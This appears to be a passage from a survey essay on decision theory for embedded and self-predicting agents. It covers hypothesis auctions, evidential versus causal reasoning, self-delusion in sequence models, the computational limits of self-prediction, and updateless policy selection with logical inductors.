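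Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the five and promises 0.5, while hypothesis 2 recommends the ten and promises 1. After four days of allowances, hypothesis 2 has (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 ≈ 0.52, which is enough to outbid hypothesis 1. The agent takes the ten, and hypothesis 2 receives 1 for its bid of 0.52. From then on, it can afford to bid 1 every day and break even.

The rich trader's strategy doesn't work in this auction. In a prediction market, a trader can push down the forecast for the ten and stop the agent from testing it, without losing money. In the auction, a hypothesis that assigns the ten no value can only make a low promise, which doesn't stop another hypothesis from making a high one. To keep the agent on the five, a hypothesis would have to promise more than the five is worth, and it would lose money every time it won.

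The same approach works when it is hard to say what the other option would have paid. Suppose a safe option pays 0.5, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option in this situation and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would pick the safe option would value the risky one at 1, switch to it, and get 0. This is another falling step, like the dieter's. But the hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises 0.5 is always correct about the payoff, so the agent learns to pick the safe option nearly every time.

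Many theories of learning would count this as a failure because they judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more reward it would have received by following some other advice throughout. An agent that always plays safe has a regret of 0.5 per round, because the risky option would supposedly have given a reward of 1 each time. It could keep its regret low by choosing at random, if the source of randomness were independent of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality requires this, since lowering regret can lower the rewards the agent actually receives. They leave the rewards of untaken options undefined.

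The agent still has to try bad options. A hypothesis that promises a reward of 1 for walking off a cliff will save up its allowances and win an auction every so often, forever. The share of days on which this happens shrinks to zero, which is better than a constant 1%, but a single such day may be fatal. The theory also covers only the immediate reward of each choice, so it ignores lasting harm. Like the theorems about logical inductors, its guarantees apply only in the long run.

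The auction produces an estimate for the option the agent takes but, unlike an inductor, no coherent set of probabilities for everything else. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could provide both. They also conjecture that one could build agents like theirs from Garrabrant's inductors by adding some randomness to the agents' choices.

### Bayesian agents and the path not taken

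The Bayesian agents that predict themselves don't use a market, but they have the same difficulty. The convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues covers only the history that the agent and its environment actually produce, so it gives no guarantee about histories that would have followed from other actions.

Suppose a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses about the ten. It gives weight 0.95 to the ten being a worthless fake and 0.05 to it being real. Under both hypotheses, the agent has a 99% chance of taking the five on any given day (the figures are invented). The agent expects 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 from the ten, so it takes the five. Both hypotheses gave that choice the same probability, so observing it doesn't change their weights. After 1,000 days of taking the five, the agent still expects $0.50 from the ten.

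An agent that plans ahead may escape, because it can count the value of what it would learn. Suppose it has 100 days left. Trying the ten today costs it $4.50 on average, but it has a 5% chance of discovering a real ten and gaining an extra $5 on each of the other 99 days. That chance is worth $24.75 on average, so the agent should try the ten. An agent that plans only today's action, and predicts its later actions from its record, counts this benefit only if it predicts that it would switch to the ten after seeing that it was real.

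Even far-sighted planning fails if the 95% hypothesis is instead that touching the ten ends the game with nothing. Trying it would then cost $475 on average, for an average gain of $25. The agent therefore never touches the ten and never sees evidence against the hypothesis. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic. They suggest adapting more active kinds of exploration to embedded agents, such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true.

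### What the theorems assume about untaken actions

Some of the assumptions behind the theory of embedded agents exist to fill this gap. One is the grain of uncertainty, which an agent can get by giving some probability to a single hypothesis on which everything happens at random. But this guarantees only that the agent has some forecast for each action. Suppose an agent gives 99% to a sensible hypothesis on which it always takes the five, and 1% to the random one. When it asks what would happen if it took the ten, it has to rule out the sensible hypothesis, on which it never does. Its whole forecast for the ten then comes from the random hypothesis, to which it gave only 1%. The agent at the troll's bridge does something similar when it concludes that it would cross only if something had gone wrong with it.

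As an agent gets surer of what it will do, the probability of its other actions can fall to zero, and a forecast conditional on them is then undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define it by a "conditional completion". They take a series of models that approach the agent's beliefs but still give every action some probability, and use the forecast that the series approaches. But different series can give different forecasts. For example, two series can both approach certainty that the agent will take the five by giving the ten a probability of 1/r, with r growing without limit. If taking the ten yields $10 in one series and nothing in the other, the forecasts for taking it are $10 and $0.

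The "sensibly off-policy" condition concerns what the agent expects of itself after an unusual action. The agent may expect to achieve less by acting as it predicts than it could by planning perfectly from then on. The condition limits how much larger this shortfall may be, on average, after the worst action than after the agent's usual one. If a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, the shortfall can be at most about 11% larger. The swimmer who fears that she will sink violates this condition. She could get 1 by jumping in and swimming but expects only 0.3 if she jumps, so the shortfall after jumping is 0.7. If staying on the island leaves her nothing more to decide, the shortfall after staying is zero.

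Errors about untaken actions do less harm in some settings. Meulemans and colleagues describe a 1993 result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about repeated games in which players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Suppose each player does what is best by its own beliefs, treats its actions as inputs, and is right about everything that happens. The players then behave exactly as they would in some Nash equilibrium, even if they are wrong about how their rivals would answer moves that nobody makes. The matching result is false for embedded agents, because their beliefs about untaken actions can support behaviour that no shared standard for judging those actions would support.

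An agent could also learn about an option from actions it wouldn't have chosen itself, which is called off-policy learning. For example, a teacher might take the ten on the agent's behalf. AIXI can learn from this because it treats actions as inputs and doesn't need to explain where they came from. As long as its environment is computable, its predictions of what it will observe converge whatever actions are taken.

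An agent that predicts its actions and observations as one sequence can find it harder to learn from actions that come from somewhere else. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter find that one such agent, a variant of AIXI, fails to learn from certain sequences that no program could produce. The actions in those sequences are patternless, like the odd bits in Kusum's example. Whether or not an agent predicts its own actions, a teacher helps it learn only about the actions the teacher tries.

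### Choosing which forecasts to test

Under separation of roles, the predictor is responsible for being accurate and the planner makes the choices. The agent that always takes the five seems to follow this rule, and all its forecasts that can be checked are correct, but its belief about the ten is false. That belief is never corrected because the agent acts on it and so never takes the ten. The party guest who stayed on the sofa differs because her forecast of 0.1 came true.

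A defender of separation can answer that the agent's lack of evidence is not a fault in the standard. A real $10 bill is worth $10, so a forecast that it is worth nothing is inaccurate whether or not anyone tests it. This answer works well for banknotes but is less convincing when the risky option's payoff depends on what the agent's own program does, because then it isn't clear what the accurate forecast for the untaken option would be.

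People avoid the trap with banknotes because they have spent other $10 notes. A predictor that favours simple hypotheses could avoid it too, by preferring "tens are worth $10" to "tens are worth $10 except here". But that preference is one of the predictor's starting assumptions, and its record with this particular ten can't confirm it.

Even in the simple case, the goal of accurate prediction doesn't settle whether the agent should test an action it has never taken. It should try the ten if the worst outcome is a wasted day, and leave it alone if trying it will probably end the game. This choice depends on expected results, so it belongs to planning. Prediction and planning can still be judged by separate standards, but nobody can perfect the predictor before adding the planner, because the planner's choices determine which of the predictor's mistakes are discovered.

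This gives some support to the weak version of the no-self-prediction thesis, which forbids only the probabilities 0 and 1. The gym-goer could be certain of its act because it never compared its options. An agent that does compare them has to give each one some probability, and the chicken rule and the grain of uncertainty are meant to ensure this. But a small probability isn't enough to make the forecast right. The Bayesian agent gave the ten a 1% chance every day for 1,000 days and was just as wrong about it at the end.

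## Whether an agent's own acts count as evidence

An agent compares its options by asking what to expect if it takes each one. What it expects may depend on more than the option's effects, because taking the option can also be evidence about something the agent can't affect. The blogger, for example, had forgotten whether idea X was in her post. Evidential decision theory let her treat writing for Alice as evidence that it was, but causal decision theory didn't.

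A predictor that learns actions and observations as a single sequence reasons evidentially unless someone changes its update rule, because Bayes' rule applies to the agent's own actions in the same way as to its observations. Researchers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own actions as evidence.

### A game against a similar player

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose the agent's payoffs are:

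| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Suppose also that, with probability 0.6, the other player runs the same decision procedure on the same problem and so makes the same choice as the agent. Otherwise, the other player chooses independently and cooperates half the time. The players exchange no signals.

An evidential reasoner works out a separate probability for each of its options. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it defects, that probability is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. So it cooperates:

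- Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4.
- Defecting is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8.

A causal reasoner uses the same probability for both options, since its choice has no effect on the other player's. If it thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, that probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. So it defects:

- Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.
- Defecting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.

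The causal reasoner would defect whatever the probability q that the other player cooperates, because defecting is worth 1 + q more than cooperating. Predicting its own choice changes only the payoff it expects. Once it is sure that it will defect, q falls to 0.2, and the expected payoff from defecting falls from 3 to 1.8.

So evidential reasoners get 2.4 on average and causal reasoners get 1.8. A causal decision theorist can answer that the cooperator still made a mistake, because it faced a player who was 80% likely to cooperate, and defecting against such a player yields an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. An evidential decision theorist can reply that defectors don't get 4.2 on average, because the players they meet cooperate only 20% of the time.

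Under evidential reasoning, whether to cooperate depends on how similar the players are. With these payoffs, cooperating is better only if the chance that one player mirrors the other is above 3/7, or about 43%.

### Similar agents and simple worlds

Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning for their embedded agents partly because they think agents are often similar to one another. Several AI systems may be copies of one model, relatives share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to the same problem. An agent that knows how it behaves can then predict how similar agents will act, even in situations where it has never seen them act.

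They define the degree of structural similarity between an agent's policy π and its surroundings ν as

log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where w(π, ν) is the weight the agent gives to the two occurring together, and w(π) and w(ν) are their separate weights. In the game above, with even odds on the agent's own choice, "both cooperate" has weight 0.4, and each player's cooperation has weight 0.5 by itself. The similarity is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. For "the agent cooperates and the other player defects", it is log₂(0.1/0.25), or about −1.32 bits.

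If every pair scored zero, the agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings would be independent. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent with such beliefs behaves exactly like an agent that treats its actions as inputs, as long as every hypothesis gives every possible history a nonzero probability. Evidential reasoning changes what the agent does only if the agent starts out believing in some connection between itself and its surroundings.

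Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses links an agent to its surroundings. A description of a world with two identical agents needs to include their program only once. If the program is 1,000 bits long, replacing one agent with an unrelated agent whose program is the same length adds about 1,000 bits to the description. They prove that Solomonoff's prior always creates this link, whichever universal computer defines the prior, and that the degree of similarity between agent and surroundings has no upper limit.

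This result doesn't show that the other player in a given game is probably a copy. The proof relies on specially constructed universes in which the agent and its surroundings share a long subroutine. Although a copy is much simpler to describe than any particular stranger, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strangers with 1,000-bit programs, and together they may have as much prior probability as the copy. A simplicity prior keeps the copy hypothesis from being negligible, but any further confidence in it has to come from experience.

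Meulemans and colleagues show how an agent's own acts can count as evidence. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical, and each cares only about the current round. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating gains an agent 1 against a copy, because both get 2 instead of 1, but loses it 1 against a stranger, whatever the stranger does. So each agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not a copy.

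Suppose each agent initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the other being a copy. The second column shows the probability that a stranger would have defected in every round so far (the figures are invented).

| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance that a stranger would always have defected | Probability that the other is a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
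| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

A copy always makes the same move as the agent, while a stranger matches it only by chance, so every match is evidence that the other agent is a copy. Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. But if the chance in the second column never fell below 0.25, the probability of a copy would never rise above one half, and both agents would defect forever.

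The standard way to stop an action from serving as evidence in causal decision theory is to calculate as if something outside the model had set the action. Meulemans and colleagues think this is correct for an agent that is outside the system it models, like an engineer adjusting a machine. An embedded agent's choice comes from within the universe it is predicting, so they consider the outside intervention artificial. If the agent ignored what its choice reveals about similar agents, its predictions would also be worse.

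Functional decision theory, another rival, also recommends cooperating with a copy. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The agent must then work out what would have happened if a fixed program had produced a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of how to do that. An embedded agent avoids this problem because it is uncertain which program it is running.

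### Self-delusion in sequence models

The opposing case starts from examples in which an agent's actions give it no information, but it treats them as evidence anyway. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model learns from records of the expert's games, which show the box chosen and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

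The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly assigns probability one to the prize being there. Now suppose the model has to play the game itself and picks a box by sampling from its own forecast. Whichever box it picks, it then assigns probability one to the prize being in that box. The right probability is still one half, because the model's choice wasn't based on any information about where the prize is.

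Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The position of the prize influenced the expert's choice but not the model's. Their remedy is to drop the model's own actions from the update:

- If actions count, a hypothesis's new weight is proportional to its old weight × the probability it gave the action × the probability it gave the observation.
- If they don't count, it is proportional to its old weight × the probability it gave the observation.

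The agent still uses its action to predict what it will see. If opening a box put the prize in it, the remedy would let the model be certain of the prize, because the action would be a cause. So the remedy requires knowing what causes what, and one may not be able to learn that from records of actions and outcomes alone.

A simulation with five slot machines shows how persistent the error can be. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model describes an expert who picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its choice as evidence, it multiplies the probability that machine 3 is best by 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the probability of each rival hypothesis by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. After normalizing, the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 0.20 to 0.33 despite the loss. If the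 model doesn't count its choice as evidence, the probability falls to 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When actions counted as evidence, the model settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it picked machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only five of the 20. When actions didn't count, the model ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three runs. Six runs is a small sample, but the calculation above explains the pattern.

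The same problem can affect language models, because a model's earlier replies are part of the text it uses to predict what comes next. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. One way to correct this in training is to let the model act, then show it what an expert would have done in the same situation and score its prediction of the expert's action. Recordings of an expert aren't enough, because once the model acts differently from the expert, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the expert would do in the model's situation.

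### A universal predictor that learns only from observations

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) applies the remedy to a universal predictor. Like an embedded agent, Ortega's agent uses a weighted mixture of programs that generate whole histories, including its own actions. But only the world's responses change the weights. The agent chooses each action by sampling from the mixture's forecast of that action.

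Ortega's argument for the rule uses two programs that make the same predictions about how the world responds but different predictions about what the agent will do. Suppose one gives going for a walk a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and they start with equal weight (the figures are invented). The agent then walks with probability 0.5. If it walks and counts this as evidence, the first program's weight rises to 0.9, and the chance of a walk the next day becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. One random choice has made the same choice more likely the next day, although the agent has learned nothing about the world.

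This agent makes any forecast it adopts accurate, like the robot whose motor ran with exactly the probability the robot assigned. The agent therefore can't use accuracy to choose between forecasts. Under Ortega's rule, only observations can change the forecast.

Those observations include what others do. In Ortega's main theorem, a coin toss decides at certain points whether the world continues a pattern or the agent has to. For example, the world might show a series of questions with answers, and sometimes leave an answer for the agent to fill in. The theorem compares the agent's answer with what the world would have written there. If the correct answers are fixed, the expected number of mistakes over all time is at most

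[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × ln(1 / w)

where ρ is the chance that the agent has to answer and w is the starting weight of the true program. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a fair coin, this is about 69 mistakes. If the agent has to answer nine times out of ten, it is about 624.

The agent must not be able to tell in advance whether the next answer will come from the world or from itself. Otherwise, a false program could agree with the true one on every answer from the world and differ only on the agent's own answers. Those answers aren't evidence, so the agent might never find out which program to follow.

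The two universal constructions share much of their structure:

| | Meulemans and colleagues | Ortega |
|---|---|---|
| Each hypothesis generates | Actions and observations | Actions and observations |
| Starting weights favour | Shorter programs | Shorter programs |
| Hypotheses can consult the predictor | Yes | No |
| After an action | Hypotheses that predicted it gain weight | Weights stay the same |
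| After an observation | Hypotheses that predicted it gain weight | Hypotheses that predicted it gain weight |
| The forecast for an option uses | Weights updated on taking that option | Weights from before the choice |
| The agent acts by | Choosing the best expected reward | Drawing from its forecast of its action |
| Reward is | The goal | One kind of observation |

Ortega's hypotheses don't need to query the predictor, because the theorem requires only a correct hypothesis about the world, not about the agent. But a world that contains another agent of the same kind may fall outside Ortega's hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues designed their class to include such worlds.

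### Where the agents act differently

Ortega's agent doesn't maximise anything, so it doesn't compare the payoffs of the options in the prisoner's dilemma. If it forecasts a 50% chance that it will cooperate, it cooperates half the time, whatever the payoffs are. To compare the update rules alone, suppose two agents both maximise expected payoff and differ only in whether they treat their own actions as evidence.

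The two rules lead to the same choice if the action is equally probable under every hypothesis, because the action is then not evidence for any hypothesis over another. They also agree if the agent already knows whatever links its action to the outcome. For example, an agent that has seen the other player's move defects under either rule, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defected.

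They can differ if something hidden is linked to both the action and the outcome:

| Case | Own actions count | Only observations count |
|---|---|---|
| One round against the similar player | Cooperate (2.4 against 1.8) | Defect (3 against 1.5) |
| Open a box that may hold $100, or take $60 | Open a box ($100 against $60) | Take the $60 ($60 against $50) |

The box case assumes a model that has learned only from the expert. The agent expects $100 from whichever box it opens but gets $50 on average, because the link between choice and outcome that held for the expert doesn't hold for the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the similarity between the two players extends to the agent's own choice, so an agent that treats its actions as evidence expects 2.4 and gets 2.4 on average.

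So self-delusion is a strong objection to using a model of someone else as a model of oneself, but a weaker one against embedded agents, whose hypotheses can include "I am only guessing". If such an agent starts out 90% sure that its choices are as good as the expert's, a single frog refutes that hypothesis. If its prior contains a grain of truth, its forecasts for the actions it takes converge to the right probabilities. The slot-machine model couldn't recover this way, because all five of its hypotheses described an expert who knew the best machine.

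The objection still applies to actions the agent never takes. Suppose a shopkeeper has opened every day for years and believes that she would close only if her business were failing. If she treats her own choices as evidence, she regards a day off as a sign that the business is failing, so she never takes one and never finds out that it would be harmless. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the problem of untested beliefs worse for embedded agents. The shopkeeper could avoid it by checking her accounts, since she would then learn nothing new about the business from taking a day off.

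Ignoring one's own actions also causes a problem. In the repeated game with a 0.2 chance that the other player is a copy, an agent that counts only observations judges each hypothesis by how well it predicted the other player's moves. The hypothesis that the other player is a copy and the hypothesis that it is a stranger drawn from the same range of policies predict those moves equally well, so the probability of a copy stays at 0.2 however often the two players' moves match.

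Such an agent can still learn to cooperate if it has a different hypothesis, that the other player's move follows its own. Meulemans and colleagues show that if this hypothesis starts with the same weight as the copy hypothesis did, the agent starts cooperating under the same condition. It then correctly predicts what it will see, but from the false belief that it causes the other player to cooperate. They also think it is harder to justify giving much weight to this hypothesis than to the copy hypothesis. Over many rounds, the two rules can lead to the same behaviour, and the starting weights matter more than the rule. In a single round the agent has no record to learn from, so the disagreement between the rules remains.

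### Which separation each construction keeps

Embedded agents keep the separation of roles. One that plans everything itself uses only its forecasts of what would follow from each option, not its forecast of what it will do. But embedded agents no longer have a boundary between themselves and the world, since a fact about an agent's own choice can count as a fact about its surroundings.

Ortega's agent keeps that boundary in its update rule, because nothing it does can change its beliefs until the world responds. But it doesn't separate predicting from acting. Its forecast of its next action is also the rule by which it acts, and it has no separate plan to judge by results, so Yudkowsky's firewall would have nothing to separate.

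Neither construction supports the no-self-prediction thesis. Embedded agents need probabilities for their current options only so that they can condition on those options, while Ortega's agent uses such probabilities to select every action. Levi could reply that drawing an action at random from a forecast isn't deliberation.

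## Whether the prediction comes in time for the decision

So far, the agents have had a forecast whenever they needed one. Solomonoff's mixture and the reflective universal inductor can always supply one because the theory ignores the time needed to compute them. The bounds on their total loss limit how badly they predict overall, but not when the bad predictions happen. A logical inductor is computable, but its guarantees don't specify when its predictions will become good, so the blogger has no assurance of a good forecast this morning, when she has to choose her audience.

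### What "timely" means

Many results about logical inductors are "timely" in a technical sense. Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of sentences, and each sentence has a target probability. The inductor assigns the targets in a timely manner if, for any margin of error, there is a day N after which the probability it gives the nth sentence on day n is always within that margin of the target.

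The inductor's early confidence about the slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 is timely in this sense. Suppose the blogger's nth post came from a program that takes 2ⁿ days to run, and every post contained a joke. An inductor that had picked up the pattern would be nearly sure of the joke in post 30 on day 30, about a billion days before the program finished. The sentence number doesn't have to match the day, since the inductor also learns to assign probabilities to sentence 2n or n² by day n.

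| Guarantee | When it holds |
|---|---|
| Provable claims in a series have prices near $1 | By day n for claim n, after some day N |
| If exactly one of three claims is true, their prices add up to about $1 | By day n for the nth trio, after some day N |
| The inductor knows roughly what today's prices are | On day n, after some day N |
| All prices together form a probability distribution | In the limit (every day for a universal inductor) |
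| The inductor can learn whatever Solomonoff's mixture can | In the limit |

Garrabrant and colleagues give no upper bound on N, here or in the theorems about self-knowledge, so nobody can tell from the theorem whether the inductor will have learned the pattern in time for post 30.

As noted earlier, no program can work out the waiting time in general either. Suppose one could, so that for any provable sentence and any margin it named a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1. Then one could find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin and a day after the named one on which the price is still too low. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. The two searches would therefore decide provability,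 which no program can do in general.

A "day" isn't a measure of computing time either. The algorithm's running time depends on details that Garrabrant and colleagues leave open, such as the order in which it lists the traders. They expect a trade-off between how long each day's prices take to compute and how many days the prices need to become accurate.

### What it costs to predict oneself

The only reliable way to find out whether a sentence about the agent's own choice is true is to run the agent, which amounts to making the decision. A diagonal argument shows that no shortcut works for every agent.

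Suppose a program P reads any agent's code and answers "goes" or "stays" within 1,000 steps. Suppose also that P is right about every agent that decides within 1,100 steps. Now consider an agent D that works as follows:

1. D runs P on D's own code, which takes at most 1,000 steps.
2. If P answers "goes", D stays. If P answers "stays", D goes.

If copying the code and reversing the answer takes at most 100 steps, D decides within 1,100 steps. P should then be right about D, but P is wrong whichever answer it gives. The same argument works for any time limit, so a predictor that is right about every agent with a given time limit must sometimes take about as long as the limit.

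The physicist Seth Lloyd extended a classic theorem about computing time to decision-making. He proved that predicting the result of one's own decision process is strictly harder than going through the process. Lloyd thinks this is why people don't know what they will decide until they have decided.

The result is about methods that must give a definite, correct answer in every case. Many individual agents are easy to predict, such as someone who has ordered white wine at every dinner for ten years. A forecast can also be coherent without being a definite answer. The beach-goer behaves much like D, and its inductor still has a coherent forecast of one half. So in the worst case, predicting a choice takes about as long as making it, but this doesn't hold for most of the choices people make.

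In 1950, Karl Popper argued that even a machine governed by classical physics couldn't fully predict itself, and he took this to suggest that the universe is indeterministic. Donald MacKay, writing mostly in the 1960s, assumed determinism for the sake of argument and pointed out that showing someone a prediction changes the brain it describes. Allowing for that change alters the prediction, which changes the brain again, and MacKay thought this would go on forever. He used this as a test to separate voluntary acts, such as choosing porridge or prunes, from sneezes and blinks.

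MacKay's regress doesn't always prevent prediction. The runner's successive forecasts of 1, 0.8 and 0.7 approach a fixed point at 0.6, and anyone who knows her map can calculate that number directly. Popper's conclusion has a more serious problem, because D is a deterministic program. *Self-Prediction*, an encyclopedia article, lists the replies a determinist can make, including that the regress doesn't stop anyone from explaining their past decisions or predicting another person's.

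### Deciding as if one didn't know

Knowing something too early can also be a disadvantage. Garrabrant introduced universal inductors because he wanted an agent that could set aside what it had already worked out. The second obstacle he describes for logical inductors, after the problem of untaken actions, shows why an agent might want this.

An agent can again take a five or a ten. It knows the value of a random bit, and a much more powerful predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus of $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would take the five if the bit were 0.

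| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the five on 0 and the ten on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

An agent that decides after learning the bit always takes the ten. If the bit is 0, no bonus is available, and if it is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. Before learning the bit, it would have wanted to commit to the second policy. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. Someone who behaves the same way whether or not she has a secret may be slightly worse off socially when she has none, but her behaviour doesn't reveal the secret when she has one.

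An agent using Wei Dai's updateless decision theory would pick the second policy, because it goes by its original probabilities. That works if the bit is like a coin toss. In Garrabrant's example, each bit is a sentence that the axioms of arithmetic leave open, and a random process determines whether it is true. It is harder if the bit is a fact the agent can calculate, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. The agent then needs beliefs under which the digit could still be even or odd. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that a well-developed universal inductor doesn't provide them, because its probabilities already reflect the digits of π.

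It is not obvious that an agent should want this. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether an agent should keep accepting bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after working out that 2 + 2 = 4. But it also asks what happens if the agent has to write a successor program before anyone can calculate the digit.

Such a bargain doesn't require impossible worlds. Suppose nobody can work out the digit today, but everyone can tomorrow. If the digit is odd, the agent can choose to pay $1. If it is even, a sponsor will give the agent $10 with some probability, which the sponsor sets today to match how likely the agent is to pay on an odd digit. For an agent that reliably pays, the bargain is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 today. An agent that would refuse gets nothing. So the agent has an ordinary reason today to want to pay tomorrow if the digit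 is odd, even though it will know the digit by then.

### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gets a similar effect by using the inductor's own history. On day n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor only as far as an early day, f(n). If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the early day for problem number 1,000,000 is about day 20.
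2. It uses that day's prices to estimate how well various policies would do. A policy is a program that takes the inductor's later prices and outputs an action.
3. It picks the policy with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally explores a random one.
4. It runs the inductor to day n and does what the policy outputs.

The policy can be as simple as "take whichever action the later prices favour", so the early stage doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In the bargain over the digit of π, if the digit is too hard to calculate by day f(n), the early stage picks a policy of paying.

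This agent fits separation of roles in an unusual way. Its later prices are more accurate forecasts, but it uses the earlier ones to choose its policy. Accuracy can still be the only standard for beliefs, but a planner who always uses the most accurate beliefs available may end up worse off.

### Agent simulates predictor

The clearest example is "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the agent can run an inductor to day 1,000,000 and the predictor only to day 1,000.

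An agent that decides at the end of a million days of reasoning can repeat the predictor's whole calculation, so it knows what is in the closed box. Whatever that is, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. The predictor can't follow all that reasoning, but it can learn that this agent always takes both boxes. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

With policy selection, events go like this:

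| Inductor's day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Agent | Picks the policy "take only the closed box" |
| 1,000 | Predictor | Reruns the agent's day 20, finds the policy and fills the box |
| 1,000,000 | Agent | Knows the box is full, and takes only that box |

On day 20, the agent can't yet calculate what the predictor will conclude, but it can expect the predictor to find out which policy it picked. It expects about $1,000,000 conditional on picking the policy of taking one box and about $1,000 conditional on picking the policy of taking both, so it picks the policy of taking one. If the predictor could run only to day 10, the agent would already know by day 20 what was in the box, and it would pick the policy of taking both.

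The best policy also depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes just under 5% of the time and get about $50 more on average than by always one-boxing. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 times that probability, q, the agent's average is $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q), which is highest when the agent always one-boxes (q = 1).

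### How early is early enough

Demski calls policy selection a dirty trick because it offers no guidance on how to choose f. Choosing the policy earlier lets the agent handle easier mathematical coins, but makes it rely on worse beliefs. Demski later objected more strongly that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs, and that an agent choosing that early would at least have to know how poor its beliefs were to avoid choosing badly.

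More stages might help. *Predictable Exploration*, which sketches the same method, considers a chain in which each stage decides how the next one will decide, but the chain still needs a first stage that is fit to be given power. In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo similarly suggested letting day f(f(n)) decide how to use day f(n). If f is the logarithm, day 4 would make that choice for problem 1,000,000. Martín Soto replied that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much, but also lead to sillier decisions at the start. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can't tell which facts to avoid learning unless it thinks hard about them or has a lucky prior. That seems right, but some choices of f might still work well in the situations an agent is likely to meet.

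Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for bargains of this kind at the start and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise them.

Policy selection has other weaknesses. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* notes that the chosen policy is locked in, so the agent can think longer about what to do only if the policy already provides for it. Demski also expects the agent to stop at the troll's bridge no matter how slowly f grows, because the early stage will eventually find the discouraging proof. Paul Christiano doubted that argument, and Demski agreed that someone should check it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to the question of when agents keep their properties over time and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

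Demski's other later objection concerns groups of agents. An agent that settles its policy first can make everyone else adapt to it, so each agent has a reason to choose earlier than the others, and therefore with less information. If two drivers are heading towards each other and each settles on "never swerve" before finding out about the other, they crash. Learning how others behave takes experience, which agents lack at the early stage. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* likewise suggests that updateless agents may do worse on average in complex environments, because they are stuck with their early beliefs and coordinate badly.

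### Committing part-way through

In a forum exchange about the two boxes, one participant proposed a less rigid arrangement. The agent could decide early to take one box, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning, and go on refining its other beliefs. If the agent instead calculates probabilities until the deadline and only then decides, the predictor can follow only the first part of the deliberation, which doesn't yet contain a decision.

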